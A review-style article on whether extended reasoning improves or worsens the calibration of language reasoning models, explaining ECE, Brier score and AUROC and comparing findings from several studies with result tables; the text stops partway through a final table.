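# Whether extended thinking improves or degrades the calibration of reasoning models

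## What calibration is and how it is measured in reasoning models

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 700 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 500 are right, it is overconfident, meaning its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration matters to anyone who has to decide which of a model's answers to check.

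Since 2024, developers have trained many of their strongest models to reason at length before answering. These reasoning models solve harder problems than the chat models before them, but researchers disagree on whether their confidence is any more reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with their chat counterparts and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the same models at different depths of reasoning and found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and become more so with deeper reasoning. Because the two studies made different comparisons, their findings do not strictly contradict each other. Some of the apparent conflict may also come from the metrics, which depend on accuracy as well as confidence.

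### How developers train reasoning models

A chat model is a language model tuned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A reasoning model has had further training to write a long chain of thought, called its trace, before the final answer. Yoon and colleagues note that, besides writing more, a reasoning model uses its trace to try alternative approaches, verify results, and backtrack, and it writes phrases such as "maybe" that rarely appear in a chat model's output.

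*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in some detail how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. Training starts from a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next token of text. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule checks each final answer against the known solution, or a computer runs the code on test cases. The algorithm then raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. The only other reward is for putting the trace and the answer in the required format. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer although no part of the reward depended on length.

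This kind of training is correctness-only reinforcement learning, which papers usually call RLVR. It has no reward term for confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so for the released R1 model DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek started from an initial checkpoint, applied reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 selected samples, and then ran a broader round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for answers people prefer. Because every stage affects the finished model, its calibration is hard to attribute to reasoning training alone.

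DeepSeek also released smaller models made by distillation, which means fine-tuning on traces from the stronger model. Other developers often distil first and then apply correctness-only reinforcement learning, though R1-Zero shows that distillation is optional.

Users can often control how long a model reasons by setting a thinking budget, which is the number of tokens or the effort level allowed for the trace. OpenAI's o3-mini offered low, medium and high effort, and Mei and colleagues estimated the matching token counts to set equivalent budgets for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Alibaba's Qwen3, an empty thinking block at the start of the response turns reasoning off, so researchers can test the same weights with and without a trace.

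### The metrics

Take $n$ answers. Answer $i$ comes with a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that, for every value $p$,

$$P(z = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by bin size:

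$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Lower values are better. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so many papers also report signed overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, again with lower values better:

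$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

AUROC measures something else, namely whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Draw one right answer with confidence $c^{+}$ and one wrong answer with confidence $c^{-}$, both at random. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving all of a well-calibrated model's confidences would raise its ECE but leave its AUROC unchanged.

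Papers group predictions into bins differently when they compute ECE, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.

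An invented example shows how the metrics differ. Model A gives a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30, so its expected calibration error is 0.30. Each right answer contributes a squared error of 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so its Brier score, the average, is 0.33. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

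Model B also gets 60 right. It gives a confidence of 0.8 on 50 questions and gets 40 of them right. It gives 0.4 on the other 50 and gets 20 right. Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.20. Of the 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in 1,200 and the two tie in 1,000, so its AUROC is about 0.71.

| | Right out of 100 | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
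|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model A, more accurate | 85 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

### How accuracy alone can lower calibration error

The last row of the table illustrates how ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, a recurring problem in studies of reasoning models. If further training brings model A to 85 right answers out of 100 and it still gives 0.9 every time, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Its confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC of 0.5 shows. The Brier score does not fully avoid this problem either. For a model with constant confidence $c$ and accuracy $p$, it equals $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, and once $p$ is above one half, both terms shrink as accuracy rises towards $c$. In the example, model A has a better Brier score than model B after the further training.

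*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero even with an uninformative signal, by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to work step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It answered 93.6% correctly and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was therefore only 0.064, even though constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar case in small models that take images as well as text. For Qwen2-VL on clean images, the model's stated confidence and a confidence read from its internals looked the same on a plot of confidence against accuracy, but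 their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92 respectively.

Mei and colleagues compared accuracy with ECE across five question sets and found a strong negative correlation for all four reasoning models they tested, from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Five sets are few for a correlation, but the mechanism is the same as in the example. If a model's confidence stays high whatever the question, its ECE mostly reflects how hard the questions were.

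Psychologists know a version of this in people as the hard-easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to isolate the effect in language models. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. Across 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than the true probability did. Average confidence was 34.2% on the one-year version, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the twenty-year version, where it was 92.0%.

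Reasoning and chat models also had similar accuracy on LifeEval. The five reasoning models averaged 54.2% and the six chat models 52.8%, so accuracy can hardly explain the gap in ECE, which was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Few comparisons match accuracy this closely. When accuracy differs, AUROC is more useful than ECE, but it can also mislead. Yoon and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, chat models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options and 85% when it was not. This cue from the test format inflated their AUROC.

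Calibration still needs to be measured separately from accuracy in newer models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that accuracy and calibration tended to rise together on proof tasks, but that the correlation was far from perfect. At the highest confidence level, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

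### Three sources of a confidence estimate

All of these metrics need a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and researchers get it in three ways. Stated confidence is a probability or phrase, such as "almost certain", that the model writes when asked how sure it is; papers call it verbalized confidence. Token probabilities are the probabilities the network assigns to the tokens of its answer, for example to the letter of a multiple-choice option. Answer agreement is the share of repeated runs on one question that give the same answer. With $M$ runs producing answers $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_M$, the confidence in an answer $\tilde{y}$ is

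$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}\}.$$

Stated confidence takes little compute and works with any model, whereas developers of closed models often withhold token probabilities, and measuring answer agreement multiplies the compute by the number of runs. Reasoning also makes token probabilities less informative, a problem Michael and colleagues encountered when they tried to use them. Once the chain of thought has named option C, the probability of the letter C in the final answer no longer reflects any earlier doubt.

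Reasoning can appear to improve or worsen calibration depending on the source of the confidence estimate, so a claim about its effect is incomplete without the source. In tests of vision-language models, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in the large majority of settings, in one case from 0.047 to 0.200. It improved the ECE of answer agreement in all sixteen settings that allowed a comparison.

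### Calibration before reasoning models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters and found their token probabilities well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But it also depended on the question format, and got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

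Preference training can worsen calibration. Developers turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Kadavath's group found that models looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF, but that just raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probability distribution, largely corrected this on three evaluations. This suggests that RLHF had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed similar damage in a much stronger model. Pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

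*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) later narrowed down the cause by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the version with added preference training. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use a proper loss, which a model minimises by giving the true probabilities, and that the preference training did not. Pretrained models can also be used to recalibrate other models. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), doing this with a small pretrained model cut the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%.

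Chat models can also state their confidence in writing, and early results on the calibration of these statements were mixed. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated sampling. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, against 0.078 for the sampled probabilities. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.350. Asking for several guesses before a confidence often improved calibration.

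Xiong and colleagues, who also tested reasoning and professional questions, were more pessimistic. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and well above accuracy. Average ECE over eight datasets was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4, with AUROCs of 0.551 and 0.627. On some tasks, agreement between answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.927 using agreement across five runs per question, compared with 0.548 using stated confidence from a single run.

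Both groups also tested a chat model prompted to think step by step, the closest thing to a reasoning model then available. Tian's group found that this did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. Xiong's group found that ECE fell, but mainly because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%.

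## Stated confidence in reasoning models and chat models

Chat models' stated confidence stayed high when they were prompted to reason step by step. To test whether reasoning training changes this, researchers need pairs of models built from the same pretrained model but trained differently afterward. In 2025, Yoon and colleagues at KAIST and LG AI Research compared such pairs, using open models with about 32 billion parameters.

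Three of the six reasoning models are based on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ is the Qwen team's own reasoning model, and OR1-Preview comes from the Skywork project. The chat counterpart of all three is Qwen2.5-Instruct. The remaining pairs are GLM-Z1 and GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, which is the only pair that shares the same weights.

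Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, and NonambigQA contains only questions with one clear reading. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and of SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Each model was prompted to reason to an answer, then assess its confidence by reviewing that reasoning, and then choose one of ten confidence classes, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

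### Results on factual questions

The factual questions are the most informative part of the study. A long reasoning trace does little to help a model recall a fact, so reasoning and chat models have similar accuracy on these questions, and a large difference in ECE must come mostly from their stated confidence.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
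|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| QwQ | 0.768 | 0.063 | 0.807 | 0.535 | 0.226 | 0.757 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
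| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct (chat) | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.711 | 0.207 | 0.650 | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.768 | 0.063 | 0.807 | 0.535 | 0.226 | 0.757 |

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-Instruct, and its ECE was 0.087 lower. The higher accuracy could explain only about a tenth of the ECE difference. QwQ provides weaker evidence because its accuracy was 5 points higher and its ECE 0.066 lower. The clearest evidence comes from NonambigQA, where four of the reasoning models were less accurate than their chat counterparts but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC, although EXAONE-Deep's ECE was only 0.014 lower.

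Qwen2.5-Instruct placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence classes. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it rarely went below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it answers most questions correctly, but more on NonambigQA, where it gets about half of them wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* (2026) also describes stated confidence in reasoning models as concentrated in a narrow range, and adds that this hampers later reinforcement learning, which can only reward confidence values that the model already produces.

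One row of the table is almost certainly wrong. QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on have the same accuracy and the same scores on three calibration metrics, to three decimal places, on all six datasets. Two models built on different pretrained models would not match this closely by chance. The error is probably in the Qwen3 row, because Qwen3's accuracy on TriviaQA was 74.2% in both of the paper's tests of other confidence formats, well below the 76.8% in the main results. The abstract published at NeurIPS 2025 still gives the count as 33 of 36 settings, of which six belong to Qwen3.

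This matters because Qwen3 is the only pair with identical weights. One of those format tests does have separate figures for it. When the models gave only a verbal label, with no probability range, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. Thinking therefore seems to improve Qwen3's calibration, although the size of the improvement in the main comparison is unknown.

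### Results on harder questions

A setting counts toward the 33 only if the reasoning model does better on every metric. The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues list are all losses on AUROC, on the multiple-choice sets where the options gave chat models a cue. Their full results contain one more loss, on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.105, worse than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.094. If that loss is counted, the total is 32, before any correction to the Qwen3 figures.

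Accuracy is a bigger confounder on these four sets. EXAONE-Deep, for example, had an ECE of 0.036 on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.156 for its chat counterpart, but it was also 21 points more accurate. That higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement in ECE.

The pattern is different on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, where R1-Distill-Qwen was less overconfident than the chat model, but its confidence was almost useless for telling which answers were right. Its ECE was 0.245, compared with 0.431 for the chat model, a far larger drop than the accuracy gain from 33.3% to 40.1% could produce. But its AUROC was 0.537, close to chance and only slightly above the chat model's 0.522. The best reasoning model on this set, OR1-Preview, reached only 0.593. Someone using stated confidence to choose which of these answers to check would gain little from switching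 to a reasoning model.

### Sensitivity to the confidence format

R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE of 0.042 depends heavily on the ten labelled classes. When Yoon and colleagues let the models state any probability, its ECE on TriviaQA rose to 0.184 and Qwen2.5-Instruct's rose to 0.195, which removed most of the reasoning model's advantage on this metric. Across the four model pairs and two factual datasets in this test, the reasoning model had the lower ECE in only five of eight comparisons.

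AUROC was much less sensitive to the change of format than ECE, and it favoured the reasoning model in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was for EXAONE on TriviaQA, from 0.688 to 0.841. The ability to rank answers therefore remains when the format changes, while a low ECE may require a suitable scale. Part of the format's effect on ECE may come from the scale's limits, since the top class counts as 95% and a model that writes its own number can give 100%.

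The decoding method matters less, though it still has an effect. The main results use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. R1-Distill-Qwen averaged an ECE of 0.070 on TriviaQA over five runs with the random sampling its developers recommend, and its AUROC of 0.767 was about the same as the chat model's 0.769. The results also vary with the choice of questions. Over five resampled sets of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the ECE averaged 0.051 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.100 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.017. That difference is unlikely to be noise, though a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could be.

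Another concern is that the reasoning models had extra help. R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely reasoned about their own confidence, even when the prompt told them to. So the researchers stopped each reasoning trace just before it ended, inserted a sentence that began "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and let the model continue. In ordinary use, these models would usually skip this assessment.

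To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the chat models a second turn to assess their confidence. On TriviaQA, this hardly changed the ECE of Qwen2.5-Instruct and raised that of GLM-4 from 0.084 to 0.150. Asking chat models for several candidate answers, or for a confidence after every step, did not close the gap with reasoning models in most cases either. The inserted sentence is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

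A later study, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), found only minor differences between the average results of instruction-tuned models and reasoning models on three sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA. It suggests this is because such questions need little multi-step reasoning, but that is hard to reconcile with the gaps in the table above, which appeared on the same kind of question. The findings may conflict because group averages can hide differences that show up when each reasoning model is compared with a counterpart from the same family. The format of the stated confidence may also contribute, given how much it mattered for R1-Distill-Qwen.

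It is less clear whether the advantage carries over to the strongest models of 2026. Yoon and colleagues found that it grew with model size on NonambigQA, but their main comparison stops at 32 billion parameters. The LifeEval comparison of life-expectancy estimates included larger commercial models and also favoured the reasoning models, but it did not use matched pairs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) covers newer systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. But it compares up to fifteen ways of estimating confidence within each model, so its results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. As more developers offer reasoning as a setting on a single model, the Qwen3 design, which tests the same weights with thinking on and off, would be the natural one to repeat.

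### Slow thinking as an explanation

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to slow thinking, their term for exploring alternatives, checking results and backtracking. In one of their examples, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It settled on Cleisthenes early and never changed its answer, but its confidence moved throughout the trace, rising when it recalled a supporting fact, falling when it brought up Pericles, and rising again once it had ruled him out.

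To see whether this happens in general, the researchers cut off each trace at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give its answer and confidence immediately. They used the factual questions, where stopping early hardly affects accuracy. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the trace on every metric, except for Qwen3's ECE. The chat models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

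With no trace, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.150 and an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, both worse than the chat model's 0.129 and 0.769 after its usual step-by-step answer. The reasoning model's better confidence therefore depends on the trace rather than on its weights alone.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to find out which parts mattered. In one version, they removed the passage in which the model assessed its confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 kept only the text that directly supported the final answer. The model read each edited trace, then gave an answer and a confidence.

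| Trace given to R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without confidence reasoning | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without non-linear reasoning | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

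Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original in all three edited versions. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Removing the hedges raised ECE but also raised AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model became more overconfident but still separated right from wrong answers well. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right while those at 65% were mostly wrong. Removing the detours harmed calibration most, and raised ECE on TriviaQA slightly above its level with no trace.

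These edits change the content of the reasoning as well as its style. A trace that keeps only the support for an answer omits the evidence against it, which would make any reader more confident. The hedging edit similarly removes doubts. In one published example, the original trace described the Order of the Elephant as Danish with the caveat "not 100% certain", and the edited version omitted the caveat. The experiment is good evidence that stated confidence depends on the content of the trace, but weaker evidence that backtracking itself produces calibration, since a straight-line argument that listed the same doubts might work as well.

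*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) supports the idea that a reasoning model's stated confidence comes from the text of its reasoning trace. A separate model that read only the traces of DeepSeek's R1-32B could recover confidence values similar to those R1-32B had stated. The stated number may therefore be largely a summary of the alternatives and doubts in the trace.

If so, a chat model should benefit from writing the same kind of text. Yoon and colleagues tested this by putting three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces into the chat models' prompts as examples. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. All three also improved on NonambigQA, where GLM-4's ECE of 0.126 was lower than that of its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1.

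The gain for GLM-4 is exaggerated because the baseline ECE of 0.150 comes from the two-turn prompt, which had worsened GLM-4's calibration. With the standard prompt, its ECE was 0.084. The test also had no comparison with three examples of ordinary, linear reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from seeing examples of any kind. The design therefore doesn't support the NeurIPS abstract's claim of "fully isolating slow thinking as the source" of the improvement. The experiment does show that a chat model can get much of the benefit without further training.

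Calibration did not reliably improve when the researchers added the word "Wait" to the end of a finished trace to make the model keep reasoning. They interpret this to mean that the quality of slow thinking matters more than the quantity. The result is compatible with Mei and colleagues' finding that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Writing a full trace instead of none gives the model a chance to raise alternatives. Once it has done that, extra text may only repeat the case for the answer it has already chosen.

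### Stated confidence and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information in its internal activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested this on factual questions with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from these activations whether the answer is right. The probe was well calibrated, but the reasoning model's stated confidence was too high. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.178 on questions similar to those used in training and 0.542 on questions from other sources. Fine-tuning the model to state the probe's estimates cut these to 0.024 and 0.113.

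The model therefore contained usable information about its own errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. The same paper cites a possible explanation from Kumaran (2026), who found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. On this account, stated confidence mostly reflects how committed the model is to its answer.

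Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the wording of the trace itself, using seven models and five datasets. They measured whether the decisiveness of a model's language matches its internal confidence, a property they call faithful calibration. For each step $s_i$ of a trace, they give the wording a decisiveness score $D(s_i)$ and estimate an internal confidence $C(s_i)$, both between 0 and 1. The faithfulness of the step is

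$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|.$$

This formula does not include whether the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer in ten runs out of ten and writes "this is certainly correct" each time is faithful, because its language matches its internal confidence, but it is badly overconfident. Another model could be just as consistent, write "this might be correct", and be right half the time. That model is unfaithful, even though its wording reflects its accuracy fairly well.

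For decisiveness, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the wording of each step, using examples drawn from research on how people interpret hedges. On short texts its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. Internal confidence is harder to define, so they estimated it in three ways:

- A hidden-state estimate combines token probabilities with the network's activations and carries confidence forward from earlier steps, so that doubt early in the trace still counts later.
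- A token-probability estimate takes the $k$ most likely next tokens at each position and computes $-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very small probabilities and the value is high. The researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1.
- A resampling estimate goes back to the start of a step, generates ten new continuations from there, and takes the share that are consistent with the original step.

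To score a whole dataset, Gani and colleagues average faithfulness over the range of internal confidence found in the model's traces, so that a narrow band containing most of the traces does not dominate. Scores for the distilled DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and the estimate, and they call these scores moderate.

Decisiveness was only weakly related to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 62.8% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On HLE, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, it answered 6.3% correctly, and its decisiveness was still 0.68.

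The three estimates often differed for the same trace. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate, but only 0.10 with the resampling estimate. This makes "internal confidence" hard to define, because a model's wording may match the probabilities of its next few words quite well but have almost no connection with whether it would take the same step again. The absolute scores also depend on choices of scale, such as the division by 8, so it is safer to compare models under one estimate than to compare scores from different estimates.

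To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two chat models with versions of the same models fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of traces from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and science problems. These were their results on SuperGPQA:

| Model | Decisiveness | Hidden-state confidence | Token-probability confidence | Faithfulness, hidden-state estimate | Median tokens |
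|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.821 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1, reasoning-tuned | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 0.529 | 7,300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.884 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5, reasoning-tuned | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.642 | 8,100 |

The fine-tuned models wrote about ten times as much and hedged far more, while their internal confidence stayed high. As a result, faithfulness fell sharply, though by less on AIME. The models had learned the cautious style of DeepSeek-R1's traces without becoming less certain by these measures. The paper describes this as an effect of reasoning training, but the training consisted entirely of distillation, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning would have done to the same models.

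This result is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that hedging and detours improve calibration, because internal confidence can itself be too high. Hedging can then bring a model's words closer to its accuracy while taking them further from its internal confidence. For example, QwQ-32B was right 11.2% of the time on HLE, with a decisiveness of 0.55 and internal confidence between 0.61 and 0.82, depending on the estimate. Its language was much too confident for its accuracy, but less so than any of the internal estimates. The studies also measure different things, since a trace full of discarded ideas will have low average decisiveness even if the model ends with a firm and justified conclusion.

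Distillation had a different effect in Gani and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-8B, which has the same pretrained base but was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Qwen3-8B combined very high token-level confidence with hesitant wording. The distilled model had lower token-level confidence and more decisive wording, so its wording matched its confidence better, and its faithfulness on HLE was 0.785, against 0.546 for Qwen3-8B. Since distillation made traces more hesitant in the other comparison, its effect seems to depend on the starting model and the traces used.

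The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-8B does not express doubt in the same way as its teacher. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was more accurate on HLE and SuperGPQA but less decisive, and its token-level confidence was lower. Because decisiveness and confidence were both lower, its faithfulness score on SuperGPQA was nearly the same as the distilled model's (0.769 and 0.766). Results from R1-Distill-Qwen and similar models may therefore not describe the larger model that produced the traces.

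QwQ-32B became more faithful towards the end of its traces, while DeepSeek-R1-8B became slightly less so. Gani and colleagues also tried prompting both models with instructions that had made chat models more faithful in earlier work, including one telling the model that it had good insight into its own confidence. Accuracy rose, but average faithfulness barely changed under any of the three estimates.

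## Calibration on mathematics compared with factual recall

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than chat models on factual questions. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested some of the same models and did not find this advantage in the smaller reasoning models, whose expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions was about the same as that of their chat counterparts or higher. Reasoning training did lower ECE on mathematics, science and logic.

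The study separates two stages of reasoning training, distillation and reinforcement learning. Its chat models are Qwen2.5-Instruct with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen in the same two sizes, are pretrained Qwen2.5 models trained further on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them long reasoning traces. DeepCoder-14B adds reinforcement learning on code to this distillation, and Skywork-32B adds reinforcement learning on mathematics. (Yoon and colleagues call Skywork-32B "OR1-Preview".) DeepSeek's much larger V3 and R1 are a looser comparison, because DeepSeek did not train R1 directly from the V3 chat model.

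The mathematics questions were the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which each model attempted five times. The study tested factual recall with SimpleQA, a set of short questions that most models get wrong, and FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises. It also covered graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA) and logic puzzles from LiveBench. The main prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a best guess, and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

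| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (chat) | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
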